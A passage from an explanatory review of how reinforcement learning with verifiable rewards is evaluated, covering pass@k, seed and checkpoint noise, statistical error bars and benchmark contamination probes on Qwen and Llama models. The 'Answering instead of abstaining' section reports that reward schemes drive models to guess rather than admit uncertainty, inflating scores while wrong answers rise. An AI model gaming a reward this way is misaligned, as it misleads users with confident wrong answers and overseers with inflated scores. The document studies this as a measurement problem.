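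Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their score, CoT-pass@k, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a response as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The effect was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva Math, which includes many physics questions.

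This result depends on an AI judge with 8 billion parameters, which checked far more solutions than people could. At large k, one wrongly accepted response among a thousand is enough to count a problem as solved. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the judge several times on each solution, and the trained model still scored well when every verdict had to be favourable. Their finding and the hand check by Yue and colleagues disagree on AIME 2024, which shows how much the answer depends on who or what checks the reasoning, although the hand check covered only a few problems.

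### Longer training

Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had fairly short training. The best-known attempt to train for longer is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), a method that Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in 2025 and that produced the Nemotron-1.5B models. To keep the model exploring over a long run, ProRL penalises drift from a reference copy and periodically replaces that copy. According to Tu and colleagues, the ProRL paper reports solutions that sampling from the starting model does not reach, with the largest gains where the starting model was weak.

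Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released models question by question, giving the starting model and the trained one at least 1,024 attempts at each. Four of the team had also co-written ProRL. The second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, only nine of them in mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved 793.

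The results varied greatly between tasks. On one kind of graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model scored 12% with one attempt and the first ProRL version scored 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training made the model much more reliable on puzzles the starting model could already solve with enough attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including graphs with 20 points to colour, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

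Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one evaluation and fail in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses are more than three times as common. ProRL therefore reached some new problems but lost access to a larger number of old ones.

### New results on both sides

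In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) suggests why RLVR loses solutions that the base model finds only rarely. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight training responses has a 92% chance of containing no correct one, in which case GRPO gets no learning signal from the problem. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer before training has rewarded it. To counter this, Zhou keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems that the base model failed in eight trial attempts. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

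Chen and colleagues argue that these losses can hide real additions to the set of problems a model can solve. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 is already close to 100%, so further training on that problem can hardly raise that score and may narrow the range of solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training data, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

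A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so such a run of failures doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore also experimented with the training. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They developed this into a method that gives such problems most of the weight. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems, and stayed within half a point of the base model on three larger tests. These results are better evidence that the losses are avoidable than that RLVR adds many abilities.

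Two papers from November 2026 support the sceptics. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* concerns physics problems in which a change of conditions makes a familiar formula invalid. Reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash on these problems. But it rarely helped with the kinds of problem that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, and neither a different reward nor more training changed that. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

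*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the base model produced the target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training with sparse rewards failed, but dense rewards, which give more frequent feedback than a single verdict at the end, raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that training only selects existing behaviour. However, a behaviour with a 0.5% chance per attempt appears at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so by the large-k test it was already within the base model's range.

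*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In a long chain of reasoning, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a solution needs 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the chain about once in 27,000 attempts, and would probably fail even with 1,024 tries. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model completes the chain 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it now regularly solves a problem that it almost never solved before. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. For forecasting, this means the base model's pass@k at a practical k is not necessarily a ceiling on what RLVR can achieve.

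### Answering instead of abstaining

On factual questions, a model can also raise its score by refusing fewer questions, which Tu and colleagues call attempt inflation. Suppose a model attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 right, for a score of 8%. After training, it attempts all 1,000, gets the same 80 right, and guesses 30 of the other 600 correctly. Its score rises to 11%, although it may have learned no new facts, and its wrong answers rise from 320 to 890.

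A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages a model to guess rather than say "I don't know", because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. If a wrong answer scored −1 and "I don't know" still scored 0, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, Tu and colleagues measured accuracy on shared items, the questions that all the compared models had attempted. They also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so an error of 0.6 means an average gap of 60 percentage points.

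| Model | Training | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared items (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Supervised, on reasoning | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | RL | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised, on reasoning | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
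| RL-Reasoning-32B | RL | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

At 32 billion parameters, the number of unattempted questions fell from 2,492 for the instruction-tuned model to 63 for the RL model, while accuracy on shared items stayed near 17%. The supervised model, which had learned to imitate written reasoning, already left only 76 questions unattempted, so reinforcement learning is not the main cause of the fall. At 14 billion parameters, the supervised and RL models' counts differed by one. These figures are better evidence about reasoning training in general than about RLVR. The count includes every response without an extractable answer, so some of the change may come from better formatting rather than fewer refusals.

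The DeepSeek models show that a model can attempt more questions and also become more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unattempted, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. On the questions both models attempted, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 7.1 points higher and its calibration error was about a third lower. Tu and colleagues note that its accuracy on the newly attempted questions was only modest, so the size of the overall gain depends on how an evaluation counts unanswered questions. Comparing the two models also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-R1's training included supervised stages.

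## Small tests, random seeds and choice of checkpoint

Two models tested with the same prompt, sampling budget and grader can still get different scores by luck. Luck matters most on small tests. On a 30-problem AIME test, a model that happens to solve three more problems than usual seems to have gained ten percentage points.

### How far chance moves a score

Suppose a model with accuracy p answers each of n problems once. Each result is 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy, is therefore

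SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on a 30-question test (p = 0.5, n = 30), the standard error is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this variance into two parts. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the problems on the test may be easier or harder than others of the same kind. If x is the model's chance of solving a particular problem, and it gives K responses to each one, then

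SE² = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

The first term is the variance between problems and the second is the variance from sampling responses. More responses shrink only the second. In Miller's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two variances 1/12 and 1/6. These are the standard errors that follow, in percentage points:

| Responses per problem | 30 problems | 500 problems |
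|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Generating 64 responses per problem, as *DeepSeek-R1* does, removes almost all the sampling noise, but an uncertainty of more than five points remains because the test has only 30 problems.

Wang (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025) notes that this remainder is irrelevant if only those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list. Readers of an AIME score usually want to know about mathematical ability in general, so it matters to them. Rerunning the test cannot reveal it, because every run uses the same problems. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on repeated runs alone.

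Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs agree, but it is a poor way to reduce noise in benchmark scores. A model that would solve one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 40% may then always solve the first and never the second. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance between problems from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller than with one random response per problem.

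### Comparing two models problem by problem

Suppose a starting model solves 12 of 30 problems and the trained model solves 15, a gain of ten points. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(8.9² + 9.1²) ≈ 12.8 points. But both models took the same test, and a hard problem is usually hard for both. A paired comparison subtracts the two results on each problem first, so the shared difficulty cancels:

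Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the trained model solved the same 12 problems and three more, the paired standard error is only 5.5 points. If it solved eight new problems and lost five old ones, the standard error is 11.9 points, although the gain is the same. Even the first case is weak evidence of improvement, because the models differ on only three problems. Under an exact test, two equally good models would produce a split this one-sided 25% of the time.

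Pairing works best when combined with averaging over repeated responses. For two typical models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many responses lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing suits RLVR because the trained model usually resembles its starting model. One of Wang's examples compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

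Few papers report such calculations, and the error bars that do appear can be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a separate study by Messing found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small.

### What *A Sober Look* varied and found

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much chance and seemingly minor choices affect scores. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing one part of the evaluation at a time.

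Hochlehnert and colleagues first varied the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. A new seed produces a new set of responses. Over 20 seeds, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. They call variations of 5 to 15 points standard deviations, but none of the AIME 2024 standard deviations in their main results exceeds 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Averages over one or two seeds were unstable. The variance was much lower with ten seeds, which they recommend as the minimum for small tests.

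Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Shortening the token limit or omitting the chat template for instruction-tuned models lowered accuracy.

Scores also varied with hardware. Across five computing clusters, one OpenRS model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by up to 6. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise that remains after averaging over seeds. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages will differ by about 4 points even on identical hardware. Two evaluation programs gave one model the same score, 26.6%, but scored another at 22.2% and 17.7%. Each score was an average over only three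 seeds, so this gap could also be chance.

The team then re-evaluated published models with one software setup, suitable templates and decoding settings tuned for each model. It used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. The table shows gains in points over the starting model. The ± figures are standard errors calculated from the reported spread between seeds, so they include variation from sampling responses but not from the choice of problems.

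| Starting model | RL-trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 1.0 ± 2.1 | 2.4 ± 2.6 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | II-Thought | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 2.1 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 | 2.9 |
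| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 2.0 ± 2.0 | 2.0 ± 1.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 10.0 ± 1.6 | −0.9 ± 1.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 0.1 ± 1.5 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 16.4 ± 1.4 | 15.7 ± 0.9 | 19.3 |

Among the models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust, significant gains only for DeepScaleR. They judged that the OpenRS models and STILL-3 had not significantly improved, and that the modest gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. RL on the Qwen base models produced significant gains, most consistently on the larger tests. The Qwen developers' instruction-tuned versions usually scored about as well as these RL-trained models or better, but Open Reasoner Zero beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six tests.

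These verdicts are somewhat too harsh on the smaller gains. The paper's opening figure compares the gains with the spread of single runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. By that standard, STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors and FastCuRL's is 3.7. Yet in the retest by Tu and colleagues, STILL-3 gained almost nothing, while DeepScaleR's gain held up. So a gain can exceed the seed noise in one setup and disappear in another.

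The team interprets the missing AIME 2025 gains as a sign of overfitting. The drop in LIMR's gain from 10.0 to −0.9 is too large to be sampling noise, but a model can also do better on one set of 30 problems than on another for reasons other than overfitting.

### Training seeds

All the seeds in *A Sober Look* are evaluation seeds, which make the same trained model answer again. A training seed changes things like the order of the problems and the responses sampled during RLVR, so each one produces a different model. Evaluation seeds are enough to show that one released checkpoint beats another, but researchers need several training runs of each method to show that one method beats another, because any single run may have been lucky. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) acknowledges that most of its significance tests compare specific checkpoints rather than methods across seeds.

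*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. In its main experiment on AIME problems, a new variant of GRPO beat ordinary GRPO at pass@1, 8.6% to 7.6%. With two other training seeds, it lost, 8.3% to 8.4% and 8.2% to 8.7%. Its lead at pass@256 was more consistent, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across all three seeds.

Repeated training is rare because it is expensive. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) ran its recipe three times independently, in experiments that took up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. The estimated ceiling on performance varied by about 2 points either way, and the paper used that margin to judge whether other changes had a real effect. More often, repeated runs are a secondary check. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), for example, takes its main results from the first run and reports three runs in an appendix.

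The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL training, uses the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level:

runs per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs. Verma's runs had a σ of about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. With a σ of 1 point, four runs of each method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain.

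Several recent papers report values nearer the low end. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, reports σ below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained GRPO and a new method with the same three seeds. The standard deviation was about half a point on an average of six mathematics tests, and the new method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points with each seed, which is good evidence from only three runs. Small tests are noisier. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found standard deviations of 2 to 3 points on AIME for a 3-billion-parameter model.

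Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ runs from about half the estimated value to six times it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) had only two control runs, but after including the variance between them, it drew no conclusions from differences smaller than about 3 points.

Chance does not explain every gain. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) took models that different groups had trained from the same starting model and compared them on problems the starting model rarely solved. The models tended to improve on the same problems, which would not happen if the gains were independent luck. However, a fault shared through the starting model could produce this overlap. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, part of the gain on many problems came from RL correcting the starting model's failure to finish with a boxed answer.

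### Choosing the best checkpoint, test or method

Training saves many checkpoints, and researchers often report the one with the highest test score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be 4.6 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the mean. The excess is 3.1 points with four checkpoints and 5.3 with sixteen. The starting model is a single checkpoint, so its score isn't inflated this way, and the whole excess is added to the reported gain. These figures assume independent errors. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters and are tested on the same problems, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller.

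Some of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead may be real. Suppose the checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement noise is still 3. The best of ten will seem about 5.5 points better than average, but only 2²/(2² + 3²), or 31%, of that lead is real, and the other 3.8 points would disappear on a new test.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured how the rule for choosing a checkpoint affected scores across 24 training setups. Picking the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget added 1.98 points to the comparison methods and 1.71 to the new method. The new method's advantage therefore did not come from selection, but selection would have added nearly 2 points to a gain measured against the starting model, some of which may reflect real improvement. Picking a different best checkpoint for each test added another 0.52 points.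 The paper notes that most RLVR papers do not report which rule they used.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score overstates its accuracy more when the test is small. Verma picked a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on about 36 questions from each of two question sets. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When the same 16 test items were reused throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The study did not involve RLVR, but choosing among checkpoints by test score carries the same bias.

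Choosing among tests or methods can also make gains look larger than they are. If a method has no effect and its developers try it on six independent tests, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons require stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such corrections, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

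The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a separate validation set and run the test only after the choice is final. *PragReST* (2026) did this for GRPO, scoring every checkpoint on generated questions that shared no items with its tests. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) applied the same validation rule to its new method and every baseline, so a baseline whose performance fell late in training could still be represented by its best earlier checkpoint.

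Choosing a checkpoint on a validation set removes the bias from the reported score, but it may not produce a better model. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) could not establish that its selected checkpoints were better than the last one. The final test must also be large enough to measure the gain precisely. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

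## Benchmark problems memorised before reinforcement learning begins

Most RLVR papers report scores on contest problems that have been on the web for years, often next to their solutions. A model's pretraining data may therefore include the test problems. If it does, the scores before and after RLVR are both too high, and subtracting one from the other removes the excess only if the model retrieves memorised answers equally often in both tests.

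Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of the test problems but gives them in only half of its attempts at those problems, and it solves 30% of the other problems. Its score is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%. If reinforcement learning makes it give the memorised answers in 90% of attempts and changes nothing else, the score becomes 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%. The reported gain is 16 points, although the model is no better at problems it has not memorised.

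Contamination can also make a gain look too small. If the starting model retrieves the answers to a memorised 40% of the test, only the other 60% leaves room for improvement. A real rise from 30% to 50% on the unseen problems then raises the overall score by 12 points instead of 20. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of contamination in all four models it tested and gives this effect as a possible reason for its modest gains on MATH and GSM8K.

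### Why a model may not give an answer it has memorised

A slight change in a model's token probabilities can make it recall a memorised solution much more often, because a solution can run to hundreds of tokens and a single wrong token can lead the model away from it. If the model picks the memorised token 99% of the time at each step, it completes a 400-token solution in about 2% of attempts (0.99^400). At 99.9% per token, that rises to 67%.

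In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this fragility in small models (34 to 344 million parameters) that they pretrained on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 40. Accuracy fell most on problems with long solutions. RLVR tends to concentrate probability on fewer responses, so it may strengthen recall much as lowering the temperature does, but this is an inference because the study did not include reinforcement learning. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on other MATH problems made the heavily contaminated models partly forget the memorised test.

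In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens of text. One version of each model saw five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, within the first 2 billion tokens. The other version never saw them. By the end of pretraining, the two versions scored about the same. They were then both trained on clean problems, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards the contaminated version led by more than 2 points in all but one comparison, and by as much as 4. Because the two versions had started nearly level, almost all of this lead came from the contaminated version improving more during the training on clean problems.

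These leads are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the margin of error on a difference between two models is between 3 and 4 points, even without counting variation between training runs. The result is persuasive mainly because the comparisons agree. Some of the lead may also be real ability. After GRPO, but not after supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated versions did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked problems were good training material and made the model familiar with the evaluation prompt.

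### The partial-prompt probe

Outsiders rarely have access to a model's pretraining data, so they look for traces of it in what the model writes. The partial-prompt probe gives the model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a test problem's words, without a chat template. The model continues the text, always choosing the most probable token, and the evaluators compare its continuation with the rest of the problem.

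Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the opening of a MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the problem exactly, with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and then generated reasoning that reached the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question, about divisors, and got the original problem wrong. Nothing in the opening points to 2^24, so Qwen is unlikely to have guessed the ending.

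Evaluators score the continuation in three ways. Exact match requires the model to reproduce the missing text word for word. ROUGE-L gives partial credit, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If the model had written 3^12 in place of 2^24, eight of the nine missing words would still match and ROUGE-L would be 0.89, but the problem would be different. Answer accuracy checks only whether the continuation contains the right answer to the original problem.

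### Audits of Qwen models

Wu and colleagues ran the probe on six tests. The table gives exact-match rates in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by the share of the problem shown.

| Test | Qwen, 80% shown | Qwen, 60% | Qwen, 40% | Llama, 80% | Llama, 60% | Llama, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
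| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for more than half of the MATH-500 problems but for none of the LiveMathBench problems, which were released after the model. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 make the fairest comparison, because their problems have the same style and only the 2024 set is older than the model. In the same test, the model completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

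Answer accuracy shows a similar contrast. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given 60% of each problem, and 72.2% when given the whole problem. On AIME 2024, averaged over 16 responses, it scored 14.2% with the first 40% of each problem and 18.3% with the whole problem, so most of its score did not depend on the rest of the problem. On AIME 2025, it scored 0.0% with the first 40% and 6.9% with the whole problem.

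The base Llama model is a weak control for answer accuracy because it rarely answers questions properly. It got 2.4% of the MATH-500 answers right from partial problems and only 1.6% from complete ones. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better comparison. It scored 43.6% on complete problems and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each problem, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess the answer or work it out from a partial statement, unless Llama has also seen some of the problems.

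A right answer to a partial problem also doesn't show that the model memorised the answer. The model may rewrite the question from memory and then solve it, as Qwen2.5-7B appears to do in the example above. At Qwen2.5-Math-7B's usual solve rate of 72.2%, the MATH-500 problems it reproduced exactly would account for about 39 of the 53.6 points it scored on partial problems. The rest could come from memorised answers, from nearly exact completions, or from the reproduced problems being easier than average.

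Tu and colleagues repeated the audit and extended it to more Qwen3 models. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 41.2% of cases, compared with 54.6% in Wu and colleagues' audit. Both teams used the same 500 problems and no random sampling, so details such as where the text is cut and how the software compares it probably affect the rate. Tu and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3-14B-Base had an exact-match rate of 39.8% on MATH-500 and 40.0% on AIME 2024, but zero on AIME 2025.

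They report answer accuracy separately, and mainly for the 80% prefix. With that prefix, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems correctly and Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2%, while both scored zero on AIME 2025.

Tu and colleagues tested whether Qwen models are simply better at completing questions by running the probe on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. With 80% of each question shown, the exact-match rate was 12.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 19.4% for Qwen3-14B-Base and 19.9% for a Llama 3 model, so the Qwen models had no general advantage. They could still be especially good at completing mathematical wording, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that templated mathematics may be easier to complete than general questions. The failure on AIME 2025 is better evidence against that explanation.

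### False alarms

A model can complete a problem it has never seen if the ending is predictable from the beginning. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens with seven models on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, the second of which is more recent than all seven models. When shown the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases overall and in 6.2% of cases on AIME 2026. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the first 80%. This also explains why both models in the table above score above zero on AIME 2025 in the 80% column.

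With 40% or 60% of each problem shown, there were no exact matches on either contest. As Anand says, the main result of Wu and colleagues therefore holds under this test. Looser scoring is less reliable. Counting a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 as a sign of memorisation, Anand flagged 22.6% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 60% shown. The rate was 31.5% for problems with eight words or fewer left to complete, but 5.5% for those with at least 25. Stock phrases explained only about a fifth of the flags across all models, fewer than Anand had predicted before the experiment. More often, the opening of a problem determined its ending, as when the last words restate a quantity already defined.

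Anand corrects for this by comparing models on the same problem. If models from other families complete the problem almost as well, its ending was probably predictable. This correction reduced the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the share fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. A signal specific to Qwen2.5 therefore remains.

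But the comparison would also discard a problem that every family had memorised, and the other families may be contaminated too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* uses a different contamination score, by which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (51.2%) looks more exposed to MATH than Qwen3-4B (45.9%). The two methods may measure different things, but Llama's low completion rate doesn't prove that it never saw the test.

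### Missed cases

The probe detects only text that a model can recite, so it can miss other text the model has seen. Anand took a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found 183 of the 346 passages in the training corpus of OLMo 2. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found no memorisation when they probed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. If both results hold, a model can train on the text of many test problems without being able to complete them.

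Further training can also remove the evidence of memorisation. The table compares exact-match rates on MATH-500 for base models and the models developers trained from them, when each model is shown 60% of the problem.

| Base model | Rate (%) | Later model | Rate (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | Wu and colleagues; Anand |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | Qwen3-14B | 7.4 | Wu and colleagues |
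| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.0 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.4 | Tu and colleagues |

The later models may have forgotten the problems, or they may only be less likely to continue a fragment of raw text. In the second case, they could still benefit from what they memorised. This matters for RLVR because many projects, including DeepScaleR and STILL-3, start from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which has an exact-match rate of only 1.2% but was built from a Qwen2.5-Math base. Reinforcement learning may also hide traces of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO weakens the signals that several other detectors rely on.

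Asking a model to finish a problem's original sentence can also miss contamination, because a model that trained on a paraphrase may know the answer but not the original wording. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to the level of GPT-4, although filters for overlapping text missed the items. The paper also points out that no outside probe can establish that a closed model never saw a test, so reports should often list the model's exposure as "unknown".

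These audits cover only models released before 2026, so they don't show how much current models have memorised. AIME 2025 is also no longer a clean test for models trained on more recent data.

### From exposure to a gain

A correct positive result from the probe shows only that the starting model has seen the problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues for distinguishing remembering an answer from learning how to answer, and a reported gain can include both.

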